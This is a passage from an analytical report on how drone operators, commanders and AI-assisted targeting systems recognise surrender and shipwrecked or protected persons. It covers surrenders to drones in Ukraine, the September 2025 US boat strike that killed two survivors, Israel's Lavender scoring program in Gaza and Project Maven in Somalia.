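Some soldiers have even surrendered to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, fast aircraft that usually destroy themselves when they hit the target. The pilot steers with live video from a camera in the nose. In April 2025, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade was flying one towards a Russian soldier when he saw it, threw away his weapon and signalled that he wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* reports that the pilot guided him out of a line of trees, and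 that the crew of a Mavic, a commercial camera drone, then took over watching him. The handover mattered because an FPV drone has a small battery and a poor camera for keeping watch on a prisoner.

In a video from October 2024, another soldier throws pieces of a wrecked armoured vehicle at an FPV drone before raising his hands and walking towards the Ukrainian positions. The newspaper Kyiv Post could not verify the video, according to GIPI's *Drone Dynamics*. Throwing metal at the drone was a hostile act, but it did not deprive him of the right to surrender afterwards. The pilot presumably had to judge whether he was surrendering or only pausing his attack.

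Soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had used only FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives to capture Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region. After one robot exploded at their dugout and another approached, the Russians held up a sign saying that they wanted to surrender, then followed drones to Ukrainian lines. A video from January 2026 appears to show three Russians surrendering to a robot armed with a machine gun.

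Nearly all these accounts come from Ukrainian units, which have much more reason to publish successful captures than failures. The accounts show that a remote operator can recognise a surrender and act on it, but they are not evidence of how often operators miss one.

Assaults without soldiers are likely to make the question arise more often. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of armed ground robots and FPV drones and no soldiers present, according to Articles of War's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a later attack near Dobropillya, in which operators used three drones and two robots with machine guns to kill five Russians who never heard the robots coming. The operators did not have to warn them, but anyone who survived the first burst and raised his hands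 would have depended entirely on what the cameras showed.

He would also have depended on the radio link. Noone attributes the spread of armed robots partly to the satellite internet service Starlink, which is harder to jam than ordinary radio. If jamming cut the link, a man who had surrendered to a robot would be facing a machine gun that no one could control. He would not know whether its operator was still watching or whether it was safe to move.

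### Killings after a surrender

By June 2026, the UN human rights office had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others who were hors de combat since February 2022 (United Nations in Ukraine). At least 16 of these killings took place between mid-November 2025 and January 2026 (OHCHR). Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, puts the total at at least 345 (Euromaidan Press, *They laid down their weapons, raised their hands*). The UN's total is probably too low because it includes only the cases that investigators have been able to verify.

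Ukrainian forces have also killed prisoners. In March 2023, the UN office said it was concerned about the summary execution of up to 25 Russian prisoners and soldiers hors de combat, often immediately after capture.

In February 2025, UN monitors said they had received reports of 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers in 24 incidents since the end of August, and that Russian soldiers had shot many of the victims "on the spot" (Reuters' *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers* (2025)). These figures are little help in judging whether drone crews can recognise surrender, because many of the victims were already in custody or standing in front of their captors. Euromaidan Press cites a Financial Times investigation that found intercepted orders to shoot prisoners. Soldiers who follow such an order know that their victims have surrendered. In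 several cases, the evidence came from Ukrainian drone crews, who filmed the killings from above.

In the best-documented drone attacks on surrendering soldiers, Russian operators apparently killed other Russians. Near Chasiv Yar, two soldiers were following a Ukrainian drone towards Ukrainian positions with their hands raised when a Russian FPV drone hit them. One died and the other reached the Ukrainian lines, according to I Want to Live, as quoted by United24 Media. In October 2025, a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a soldier who was trying to surrender near Orikhiv, according to the Ukrainian military, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025).

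In both cases the Ukrainian side says the operators killed the men because they were surrendering. This is plausible, but a video from a Ukrainian drone would prove only what that drone's camera could see. At Chasiv Yar, the men were walking in the open with their hands up, probably for minutes. An FPV pilot has to keep the target in view while steering towards it, so he very likely saw their posture. Even if he mistook them for Ukrainians, he was attacking men with raised hands.

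The evidence from Orikhiv is weaker. A drone that drops explosives has to hover almost directly above its target, so the operator had time to look, but raised arms are hardest to see from that angle. He might have noticed that the man had no weapon and was heading for the Ukrainian lines. Without the Russian video or radio traffic, nobody can be sure that the operator recognised a surrender.

Attacks in which the operator missed the surrender signal are much harder to document. The best record is the attacker's video, which ends when an FPV drone explodes. The attacker's army decides whether to release the video, and the person who gave the signal is usually dead.

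Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that teaches the law of war, published the booklet *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* in 2026. It lists attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations committed with unmanned systems. According to the booklet, operators are responsible for such attacks, and so are commanders who knew or should have known of them and failed to act. A commander who regularly reviews his unit's videos might therefore have to check them for surrenders that his pilots missed.

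### What an FPV pilot can see and do

An FPV pilot can see the area ahead, change direction and adjust the approach, as T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* explains. But the camera has a wide-angle lens, which is good for flying and bad for detail. If it spreads 720 pixels over 120 degrees, each pixel covers one sixth of a degree, or about 0.0029 radians. The distance at which an arm 10 cm thick fills the width of one pixel is:

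0.1 m ÷ 0.0029 ≈ 34 m

At 100 km/h, or about 28 m a second, the drone covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. A pilot who takes 0.7 seconds to react has half a second left to steer away. The video feed may also break up as the drone descends, because hills and trees block its radio signal. A man who throws up his arms at the last moment could be surrendering or shielding his face, and the pilot has almost no chance of telling which.

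That excuses only an attack at full speed on someone who signals late. At 10 km/h, the same 34 m would take 12 seconds. Many FPV teams also work with a camera drone whose crew watches from a distance through a better lens and can tell the pilot to break off the attack. Drones that send video through an optical fibre keep a clear picture until impact, so their pilots cannot blame a bad radio signal.

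A pilot who breaks off the attack may lose the drone anyway, because its battery lasts only minutes and landing it with a live warhead can be dangerous. The pilot also cannot hold the surrendering soldier, who may return to his unit unless another drone takes over or troops are nearby. These problems give the pilot a strong incentive to attack, but they don't change the legal position. The American manual itself says that a force may not refuse a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical.

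### Surrender after target lock

Some FPV drones carry software that can finish the attack if jamming or terrain cuts the radio link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software stores the pattern of pixels at that point. In each new video frame, it finds the most similar patch and steers the drone to bring that patch closer to the centre of the picture. The pilot has chosen the target, which distinguishes these drones from those that select one without an operator.

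The target may turn, bend down or appear larger as the drone approaches, so the software keeps updating the stored pattern. When a man drops his rifle and raises his arms, the tracker processes this as another change of shape and continues to follow him. A better tracker would be less likely to lose him, but recognising the gesture would require a separate program connected to something that could stop the attack.

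If the link fails 300 m from the target, a drone flying at 28 m a second takes about 11 seconds to arrive. In that time, a soldier can notice the drone, throw away his weapon and put up his hands. Without the link, the pilot can no longer see the surrender or cancel the lock.

An artillery shell cannot turn back either, and a gunner does not break the law if someone surrenders while the shell is in the air. Under Buchan's test, it is unreasonable to expect a pilot with a blank screen to notice raised hands. The legal question is therefore about the moment the pilot locked on. If the man was already signalling surrender, or if the pilot had seen him drop his weapon and was waiting to see what he would do next, the later loss of the link is no defence.

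The comparison with artillery is limited because a drone, unlike a shell, has a camera and can steer. Its makers can program it to turn away when the link fails, or to continue only if it locked onto its target within the last few seconds. They can also let it lock only onto vehicles. Turning away would spare soldiers who surrender, but it would also let the enemy defeat the drone by jamming it, which the software is meant to prevent.

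## The shipwrecked survivors of a US boat strike, September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, filmed two survivors on the wreckage for about 45 minutes, and then killed them. The admiral who gave the order reportedly did not think their waving amounted to surrender. Shipwrecked people do not have to signal anything to be protected, whereas a soldier surrendering to a drone has to make his intention clear to whoever is watching.

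The public has seen only the edited video that President Donald Trump posted the same day, which does not show the survivors. Accounts of the survivors come from people who watched the full recording or heard the admiral, Frank Bradley, explain his decision to members of Congress that December. Many of these people spoke anonymously, and they disagree about some of what the two men did.

### The strike and the 45 minutes that followed

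The attack was the first in the Trump administration's campaign against alleged drug boats. In August, defence secretary Pete Hegseth had signed an order to sink such boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews, according to officials quoted in The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*. At the time of the attack, Bradley headed Joint Special Operations Command, which runs secret missions by elite units. He directed the attack from an operations centre in North Carolina, with his deputies, his senior lawyer and specialists in intelligence, targeting and munitions.

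A surveillance aircraft followed the boat, and analysts grew more confident that the 11 people aboard were carrying drugs, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*. The New York Times reported that the boat seemed to have turned around before the attack.

The first munition exploded in the air above the crew, showering them with shrapnel and killing nine people, according to Reuters' *Video shows final, confused moments of survivors of U.S. boat strike*. When the smoke cleared, the video showed two shirtless men clinging to a severed piece of the bow. They had no weapons or visible communications equipment.

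Just Security puts the gap between the first two strikes at 41 minutes. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said there were 48 minutes of video, and one of Reuters' sources said the video followed the men for about an hour. In The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes*, a source familiar with Bradley's briefings said the military had a clear view of the men for at least 35 minutes. The source added that there were no other vessels in the area and no time pressure. Then, on Bradley's order, a missile killed the two men, and two more missiles sank what was left of the boat.

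One of Reuters' sources said, "You could see their faces, bodies," which allows a rough estimate of the picture's resolution. A face is about 15 cm wide and would have to span perhaps five pixels to be recognisable as a face, so each pixel probably covered no more than 3 cm. A 60 cm arm would then be at least 20 pixels long, compared with 4 pixels at the coarser resolution assumed earlier for the World Central Kitchen strike. The people in the operations centre could therefore see what the men were doing with their arms, and had time to replay the recording if they were unsure.

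### Bradley's reasons

Bradley told lawmakers he believed there was cocaine in the quarter of the boat that was still afloat. According to The Intercept's sources, he said the survivors could have drifted ashore or met another vessel, and might then have rejoined "the fight". A US official familiar with his thinking told The Intercept that Bradley did not see the waving as a "two-arm surrender".

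The evidence for cocaine in the wreck seems to have been weak. Bradley concluded that the cocaine probably kept the wreckage afloat, according to Reuters' sources. But a capsized bow can also float on trapped air or on foam built into the hull. None of the published accounts mentions anyone seeing drugs in the wreckage.

Even if he was right, there was no need to hurry. In a current of one knot (1.85 km/h), wreckage drifts about 1.4 km in 45 minutes and 44 km in a day. An aircraft could have kept it in view while a ship came to collect the men and search for the drugs. Just Security notes that the United States had large forces in the region and that nothing suggests a rescue would have endangered those forces.

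Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the strike by arguing that the survivors could have called other traffickers, who might have come first, according to Vazquez and Robertson's Washington Post report, *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*. But a lawmaker familiar with the briefings told the newspaper that there was no radio, and that military leaders had said only that the men might "look" for one on the boat, which had burned and then capsized. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations forces, said that even calling for help would not have made the men combatants.

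The military has also described the second strike as an attack on the drugs rather than on the survivors. That would make the two deaths incidental, but the attackers would still have had to take feasible precautions. Just Security suggests that they could have dropped a raft and let the men get away before hitting the hull. The attackers had been watching for more than half an hour, so it is hard to see why this or some other form of rescue was not feasible.

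Bradley consulted his senior lawyer before both the initial attack and the follow-up. According to a lawmaker who spoke to The Intercept, Bradley told Congress that she had considered the second strike lawful, and that after an initial debate nobody in the room dissented. Her advice has not been published, and a former colleague of hers said they would be "completely shocked" if she thought the strikes were lawful. If Bradley's account is accurate, legal advice removed a reason to stop, as it had for the Apache crew in Iraq in 2007. The initial debate also suggests at least one person in the room realised the men might be protected.

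The waving may also have made no difference because the second strike may have followed an order to leave no survivors, which is illegal in any armed conflict. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order before the mission to kill everybody, and that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. Cotton and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, both said after the briefing that Bradley had denied receiving such an order. Hegseth said he had left the room before the second strike and "did not personally see survivors", but he called Bradley's decision correct.

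### What different viewers saw in the same video

After Bradley showed the video to senior lawmakers on 4 December 2025, Democrats generally condemned the strike and Republicans defended it. Cotton called it "righteous" and said he would have given the same orders. Himes said the video was one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. People on the same side also disagreed about what the video showed.

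| Question | Accounts that favour the strike | Accounts that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the men signal? | Bradley did not see a "two-arm surrender", according to a US official | Smith said they signalled to nobody; five people told The Intercept they must have been waving at the aircraft |
| Did they try to right the hull? | Cotton said they did, so that they could "stay in the fight" | A Reuters source said they tried and failed; a source for The Intercept said they did not try |
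| Could they call other traffickers? | Cotton said they could have used a radio | A lawmaker told Vazquez and Robertson that there was no radio |

The accounts may differ partly because the video is long and viewers remembered different parts of it. Smith may also have meant that the men were not signalling to other traffickers, which would be consistent with their waving at an aircraft. Only the full recording could settle whether they tried to turn the hull over, or whether either man raised both arms. One lawmaker who watched it thought at least one of them had raised both arms.

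Trying to right the boat is almost no evidence of what the men meant to do next, because they would have done it whether they wanted to deliver cocaine or avoid drowning. The dispute over the hull therefore matters less than it seems. Cotton took the attempt as proof of continued fighting because he already regarded the men as fighters and their cargo as a weapon. The people who watched Zemari Ahmadi load water containers in Kabul made a similar mistake, except that they had misidentified the containers. Viewers of the Caribbean footage could agree on every object in it and still disagree about whether the two men were dangerous.

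A former US official told The Washington Post that some of the military personnel who saw the strike or the briefing slides asked why American forces were killing people who were stranded and posed no threat. So the video was clear enough for others in Bradley's profession to recognise men in distress.

### Distress signals and surrender signals

Surrender is a decision that a fighter has to communicate, while shipwreck is a condition, so whether the men were shipwrecked does not depend on whether they made a "two-arm surrender". The US Defense Department's manual, as quoted by Just Security, counts people as shipwrecked if they need assistance and care and refrain from hostile acts, and requires nothing more. Someone clinging to a wet hull may also be unable to raise both arms without losing their grip.

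Distress signals also differ from signals of surrender. One of the distress signals listed in the international rules for preventing collisions at sea is to stretch out both arms to the sides and slowly raise and lower them repeatedly. A surrendering soldier usually keeps his hands up and still to show that they are empty. Someone looking only for that gesture might see moving arms and conclude that the person is not surrendering. That could be correct, but a shipwrecked person would still not be a lawful target.

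People familiar with the briefings could not tell whether the men were asking for help or asking the aircraft not to fire. Either message would have been a reason to hold fire. Eugene Fidell, a former Coast Guard lawyer who now studies military justice at Yale, said that waving is a way to attract attention and that American forces should have saved the men.

The survivors may not have known that anyone had attacked them. Just Security points out that they could have blamed the explosion on an engine failure or a floating mine. Officials later said that the military had used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane, according to the title of a video that accompanies CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). If the men saw that aircraft, they would naturally have waved for rescue and would have had no reason to surrender to it.

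The government's best argument about the men's status relies on two other conditions in its manual. To count as hors de combat, a person must be "wholly disabled from fighting" and, according to Reuters, must not attempt to escape. Turning the hull over could be an attempt to escape. But the escape condition makes most sense when somebody is trying to capture the person, and no published account mentions an attempt to capture these two. Without an engine, the boat would also not have taken them far.

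The possibility that they would return to smuggling is an even weaker argument. Almost any shipwrecked sailor might be rescued and fight again, so an exception for people who could recover would leave hardly anyone protected. As quoted by Just Security, the commentary to the San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare that legal and naval experts wrote in the 1990s, calls attacking shipwrecked people a war crime even if they are fit enough to fight again. They lose protection only if they resume hostile acts.

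Courts rejected similar defences after both world wars. In 1918, a German submarine sank the Canadian hospital ship Llandovery Castle and fired on survivors in lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921, holding that the rule against killing shipwrecked people was "simple" and "universally known". In 1944, the crew of another German submarine fired a machine gun and threw grenades at survivors of the Greek ship Peleus. Their commander, Heinz Eck, argued that he had to destroy the wreckage because aircraft might spot it and the rafts might carry signalling equipment. A British military court sentenced him and two others to death.

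Eck's defence resembles the American one, since both treat the wreckage as the target and the people on it as incidental. The main difference is that Eck had some reason to fear for his own submarine, while nobody suggests that the two men in the Caribbean could have harmed the aircraft above them. The Defense Department's own manual cites the Llandovery Castle case and uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

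No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the decision to kill the survivors. The detailed accounts describe people watching the video, consulting a lawyer and giving the order, but they do not rule out that software was used in the earlier intelligence work that picked out the boat. A program that looked only for raised hands could make the same mistake as the operations centre. Even if a program had recognised that the survivors were shipwrecked, this would have helped only if Bradley had accepted that shipwreck was what mattered.

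### Whether the United States was at war

The Trump administration claims that the United States is in an armed conflict with at least 24 criminal and militant groups in Latin America. According to The Intercept, a classified Justice Department opinion treats drugs on boats as lawful military targets because cartels can use the proceeds to buy weapons. Officials told the magazine that the department did not sign the opinion until days after the 2 September strike. In November 2026, Hegseth still defended the campaign as a "lawful operation ordered by the commander-in-chief" (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and ‘successful’ after calls for impeachment*).

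Most specialists in the law of war reject this. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* explains that an armed conflict between a state and a non-state group requires a group organised for military operations and violence of sufficient intensity. A few of the groups, such as Colombia's National Liberation Army (ELN), may be organised well enough, but only the United States has used military force against the other side.

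Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies. It allows officials to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life from an imminent threat. The United States has long stopped drug boats by boarding them, firing warning shots or disabling their engines. Boarding also lets officials correct mistakes. Just Security cites Coast Guard figures showing that 21% of the vessels the Coast Guard stopped off Venezuela in the 13 months to October 2025 had no drugs.

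The administration replies that the drugs kill Americans. That may justify vigorous policing, but it does not make a smuggler a fighter. Just Security compares the smuggler to a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port during a real war. The truck is a lawful target, but the driver is not, because too many steps separate his work from the harm. A smuggler is carrying cocaine rather than ammunition, and he is even further removed from the harm because the drug will be sold later to unknown buyers.

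These specialists therefore consider the second strike unlawful whether or not there was an armed conflict. If there was none, the men were criminal suspects who threatened nobody. If there was one, they were most likely civilians, and even if they were fighters, they were protected because they were shipwrecked. The specialists add that the killings can be war crimes only if there is a war. Otherwise, they say, the killings were extrajudicial and American laws against murder apply. If the administration is at war, as it claims, it has wider powers to attack boats, but the killing of survivors is also a potential war crime.

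### Later survivors

The Intercept reported that US forces appeared to refrain from killing survivors of later boat strikes. An official briefed on the campaign took this as proof that the military knew it had been wrong. Their restraint is some evidence of that, although commanders may simply have wanted to avoid another controversy. Either way, they were evidently able to recognise survivors and hold their fire. Their record on rescue is less encouraging, as five strikes with known survivors show.

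| Date | Survivors of first attack | US response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | 2 | Fired three more munitions | Both died |
| 16 October 2025 | 2 | Rescued them | Went home to Colombia and Ecuador |
| 27 October 2025 | 1 | Alerted the Mexican navy | Search teams did not find him |
| 16 June 2026 | 2 | Alerted the US Coast Guard | Search stopped a day later |
| 21 June 2026 | 6 | Alerted the US Coast Guard | Unclear at the time |

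The details of the two June strikes come from military statements and an Associated Press report, *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026). The Coast Guard said it found "no signs of survivors or debris" from the 16 June strike. These accounts confirm the rescue of only two of the 11 people who survived the first attack in the four later cases. In *US Boat Strike Kills Two, Leaves Six ‘Survivors’*, written for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) says that many survivors of the campaign have drowned because rescue was slow.

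If an armed conflict exists, as the administration claims, the US Navy's handbook requires forces to search for and rescue the shipwrecked, as far as their own security allows. Peacetime law also requires ships to help people in distress. In 1988, the US Navy court-martialled the captain of the USS Dubuque for giving inadequate help to 80 Vietnamese refugees adrift in the South China Sea.

The military planned these strikes on small boats and, after the first few, had every reason to expect survivors. It could have stationed a ship within reach or equipped an aircraft to drop life rafts. Without such preparations, an aircrew can recognise shipwrecked people and still be unable to get them out of the water. Calling the Coast Guard may then be the best it can do, as it may be after an unexpected accident far from land.

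### The death toll and the promised inquiry

By 30 November 2026, the military had disclosed 73 attacks, and the Associated Press had counted at least 246 deaths, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). A strike on 5 December killed two more people, raising the total to at least 248 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Military Reports Two Dead in Caribbean Strike* (2026)). The administration has published little evidence about who the dead were.

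In August, the Pentagon sent Congress an unreleased report which found that boat strikes killed no civilians in 2025, according to officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). The strikes killed more than 120 people that year. Pentagon briefers had told officials that the military did not need to identify everyone it killed, only to show a connection with a listed group or an affiliate. This makes the count of zero civilians hard to believe, and the count may reflect how the Pentagon classified the people aboard rather than what it learned about them. Turse also reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed on 2 September may have been victims of human trafficking. If so, the two men on the hull might have been passengers with no part in smuggling, which the video could hardly have shown.

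Relatives of people killed in other strikes have begun legal action. The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in December 2025. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in an October 2025 strike sued the US government in a federal court in Massachusetts.

Congress has so far done little more than ask questions. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Pentagon had left the survivors out of its briefings for months and that lawmakers learned of them from the press. On 10 November 2026, the House voted 211 to 204 to block Hegseth's impeachment (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*). One of the eight charges, "Extrajudicial Killings", concerned the boat strikes.

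Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Smith, who expects to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to investigate the campaign and question the officials who made the decisions, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). He also said Democrats could try to cut off the campaign's funding, although Trump could veto that.

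Reed has asked for the unedited videos, the orders, and the audio, transcripts and chat logs from 2 September. The video would settle what the men did. The logs might show which question Bradley asked his lawyer, whether the men had surrendered or whether they were shipwrecked.

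## AI-generated target lists in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The people who ordered the killing of two shipwrecked men in the Caribbean had watched them on video for more than half an hour. When software helps draw up a target list, much of the decision is made earlier, using phone records, old satellite images and other stored data. A program that receives only phone records cannot detect an emblem, a bandage or a raised hand. It may classify a rescue worker as a fighter before anyone has watched him on video, and a pilot later ordered to bomb his house has little reason to question the order.

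### How Lavender scored people

The best-known example is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence officers used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It became public through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call that appeared in the same week as the strike on the World Central Kitchen convoy. The investigation relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They described a process with five steps:

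1. The army gave the program data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group.
2. The program learned which characteristics, or features, these people had in common.
3. It searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
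4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when the person came home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night.

The army has not published the features Lavender uses. +972 Magazine takes its examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, and its example features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In wartime, these are also common among people who are not fighting. A rescue worker in Gaza may share a group chat with officials of the Hamas-run government, replace a broken phone and move several times because of the bombing.

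The process also has no obvious way to account for a change in someone's condition. A fighter too badly wounded to defend himself is hors de combat, and his family may take him home to nurse him. Software that tracks people to their homes would then report his arrival, which is the signal to attack.

### A loose label in the training data

The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of known militants. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said this happened because the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data as examples of operatives.

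*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes Lavender as an example of supervised classification. Such a program reproduces whatever its training labels mean in practice.

Suppose the training data covers 900 fighters, 100 civil defence workers and 10,000 other residents. One pattern in the data is a burst of calls to a government control room straight after an air strike. It appears in the records of 9 fighters (1%), 80 civil defence workers (80%) and 10 other residents (0.1%), or 99 people in all. A simple program would score anyone with this pattern as follows:

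score = people with the pattern labelled "operative" ÷ everyone with the pattern

| How the team labels civil defence workers | People with the pattern labelled "operative" | Everyone with the pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not operatives | 9 | 99 | 9% |
| Operatives | 89 | 99 | 90% |

The calls are the same in both rows, and the program has worked correctly each time. Collecting more data with the loose label would only increase the program's confidence. The error would also spread to people who were never in the training data, such as a volunteer medic who calls the same control room. The source himself said that choosing this label would lead the program to select people with "a civilian communication profile".

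The IDF (2024) says in a description of its targeting rules that people are lawful targets if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker who does neither is protected while doing rescue work and is an ordinary civilian when asleep at home, even if Hamas runs the government that employs them. If the source is right, the people who labelled the data used a broader definition of a fighter than the army's lawyers did.

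The officers could also widen the definition after training. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that when the day's targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. So at least one user knew that the list included rescue workers. He did not say how many of them the army bombed.

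### How a 10% error rate grows with the list

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its general use. The number of people wrongly listed depends on the length of the list as well as on the error rate:

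1,000 approved names × 10% = 100 people

B. said the program marked 37,000 people at its peak. If the same 10% error rate applied to all of them, 3,700 were listed by mistake. That figure does not include the relatives and neighbours who might die with them. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

A program can be right about nearly every civilian and still produce a list like this, because Gaza has so many more civilians than fighters. The 3,700 errors would make up a tenth of the list but only about one in 600 of Gaza's civilians.

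The sample of 300 names was large enough to give a fair estimate, since random variation would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. What the checkers counted as correct matters more. If they counted a civil defence worker employed by the Hamas-run government as "affiliated" with Hamas, the check would record a failure to recognise a protected person as a correct identification. +972 Magazine takes the 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing, but the real share of such people may have been higher.

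The error rate would also change with the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with the highest scores are misidentified, a rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold adds another 1,000 people, who resemble known militants less closely, and 300 of them are misidentified. The list now has 400 errors among 2,000 names, or 20%, so an approval based on the first sample would rest on an outdated error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it.

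Some of the officers defended the approach. One said there was no time in war to build a case against every junior target. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which is a serious argument after what frightened soldiers did in Shejaiya. The army has not published an error rate for human analysts, so it is unknown whether Lavender made more mistakes than they did. The number of people listed by mistake also depends on the total number of names. If analysts produced 100 names and got 20% wrong, they would wrongly list 20 people. A program that produced 1,000 names and got 10% wrong would wrongly list 100.

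### Twenty seconds of checking

The officers said the only human check on a junior target, before someone considered how many civilians the bomb might kill, was to make sure the target was a man. The army assumed that Hamas's military wing contained no women, so it treated a woman's name or voice as a sign that the program had made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours.

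This check would catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife, but not one that had passed to his son or brother, which B. described as the most common kind of mistake. Every male paramedic and civil defence worker would also pass the check.

If the training team knew which people worked for civil defence, the army could have used the same records to remove them from the target list, or at least to send their names to an analyst for a proper review. Such a filter would miss volunteers and new recruits, but it would take almost no time per name.

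Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without examining it properly. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates it with a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review a man's risk score. The analyst skips some of the evidence and accepts the score. B. described something more deliberate. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that the procedure required nothing more. Training analysts to be more sceptical would not have helped much if they had no time or duty to look at the evidence.

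### The army's denial

The IDF rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", or one that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack.

The IDF's longer description of its rules, last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database". Under these rules, an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The rules do not allow a person's presence in the database to be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF argues that such tools make errors less likely because they give analysts more complete and up-to-date information.

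The army and the officers may disagree more about how Lavender is used than about what it is. Opinio Juris suggests that Lavender automatically fills a "layer" of a database with people who match a profile. If so, the army's description of it as a database and the officers' claim that it picks people out can both be true. However, the army's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a colonel in charge of Unit 8200's AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, he described a machine that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021 to find Hamas missile squad commanders. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing an earlier system, but the army's denial covers all its systems.

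The rules do not show how much checking took place, since the officers' complaint is that a 20-second check had replaced a real one. The officers' accounts are also not entirely consistent. Most describe heavy use of Lavender's lists after the army approved it, about two weeks into the war, but one says that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. The number of people who died because of the program could differ greatly depending on which account is right. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

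The officers' account of the brief check is believable because they were describing their own conduct and it reflects badly on them. The army could test their account by publishing how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is the US military's main programme for AI in targeting. Its early software used computer vision to detect objects such as vehicles and people in drone video, whereas Lavender rated people by their data. Of the four steps from a sign to a halted attack, Maven helped with registering what was there. Google worked on it until protests led the company to withdraw in 2018, and the American data company Palantir then took over (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines video, radar, satellite images and text on one screen.

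Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an air base that US special forces used against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used it to divide Airwars' records of US strikes into the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. The Intercept and Airwars published the study jointly in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them:

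| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by at least 40% |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |

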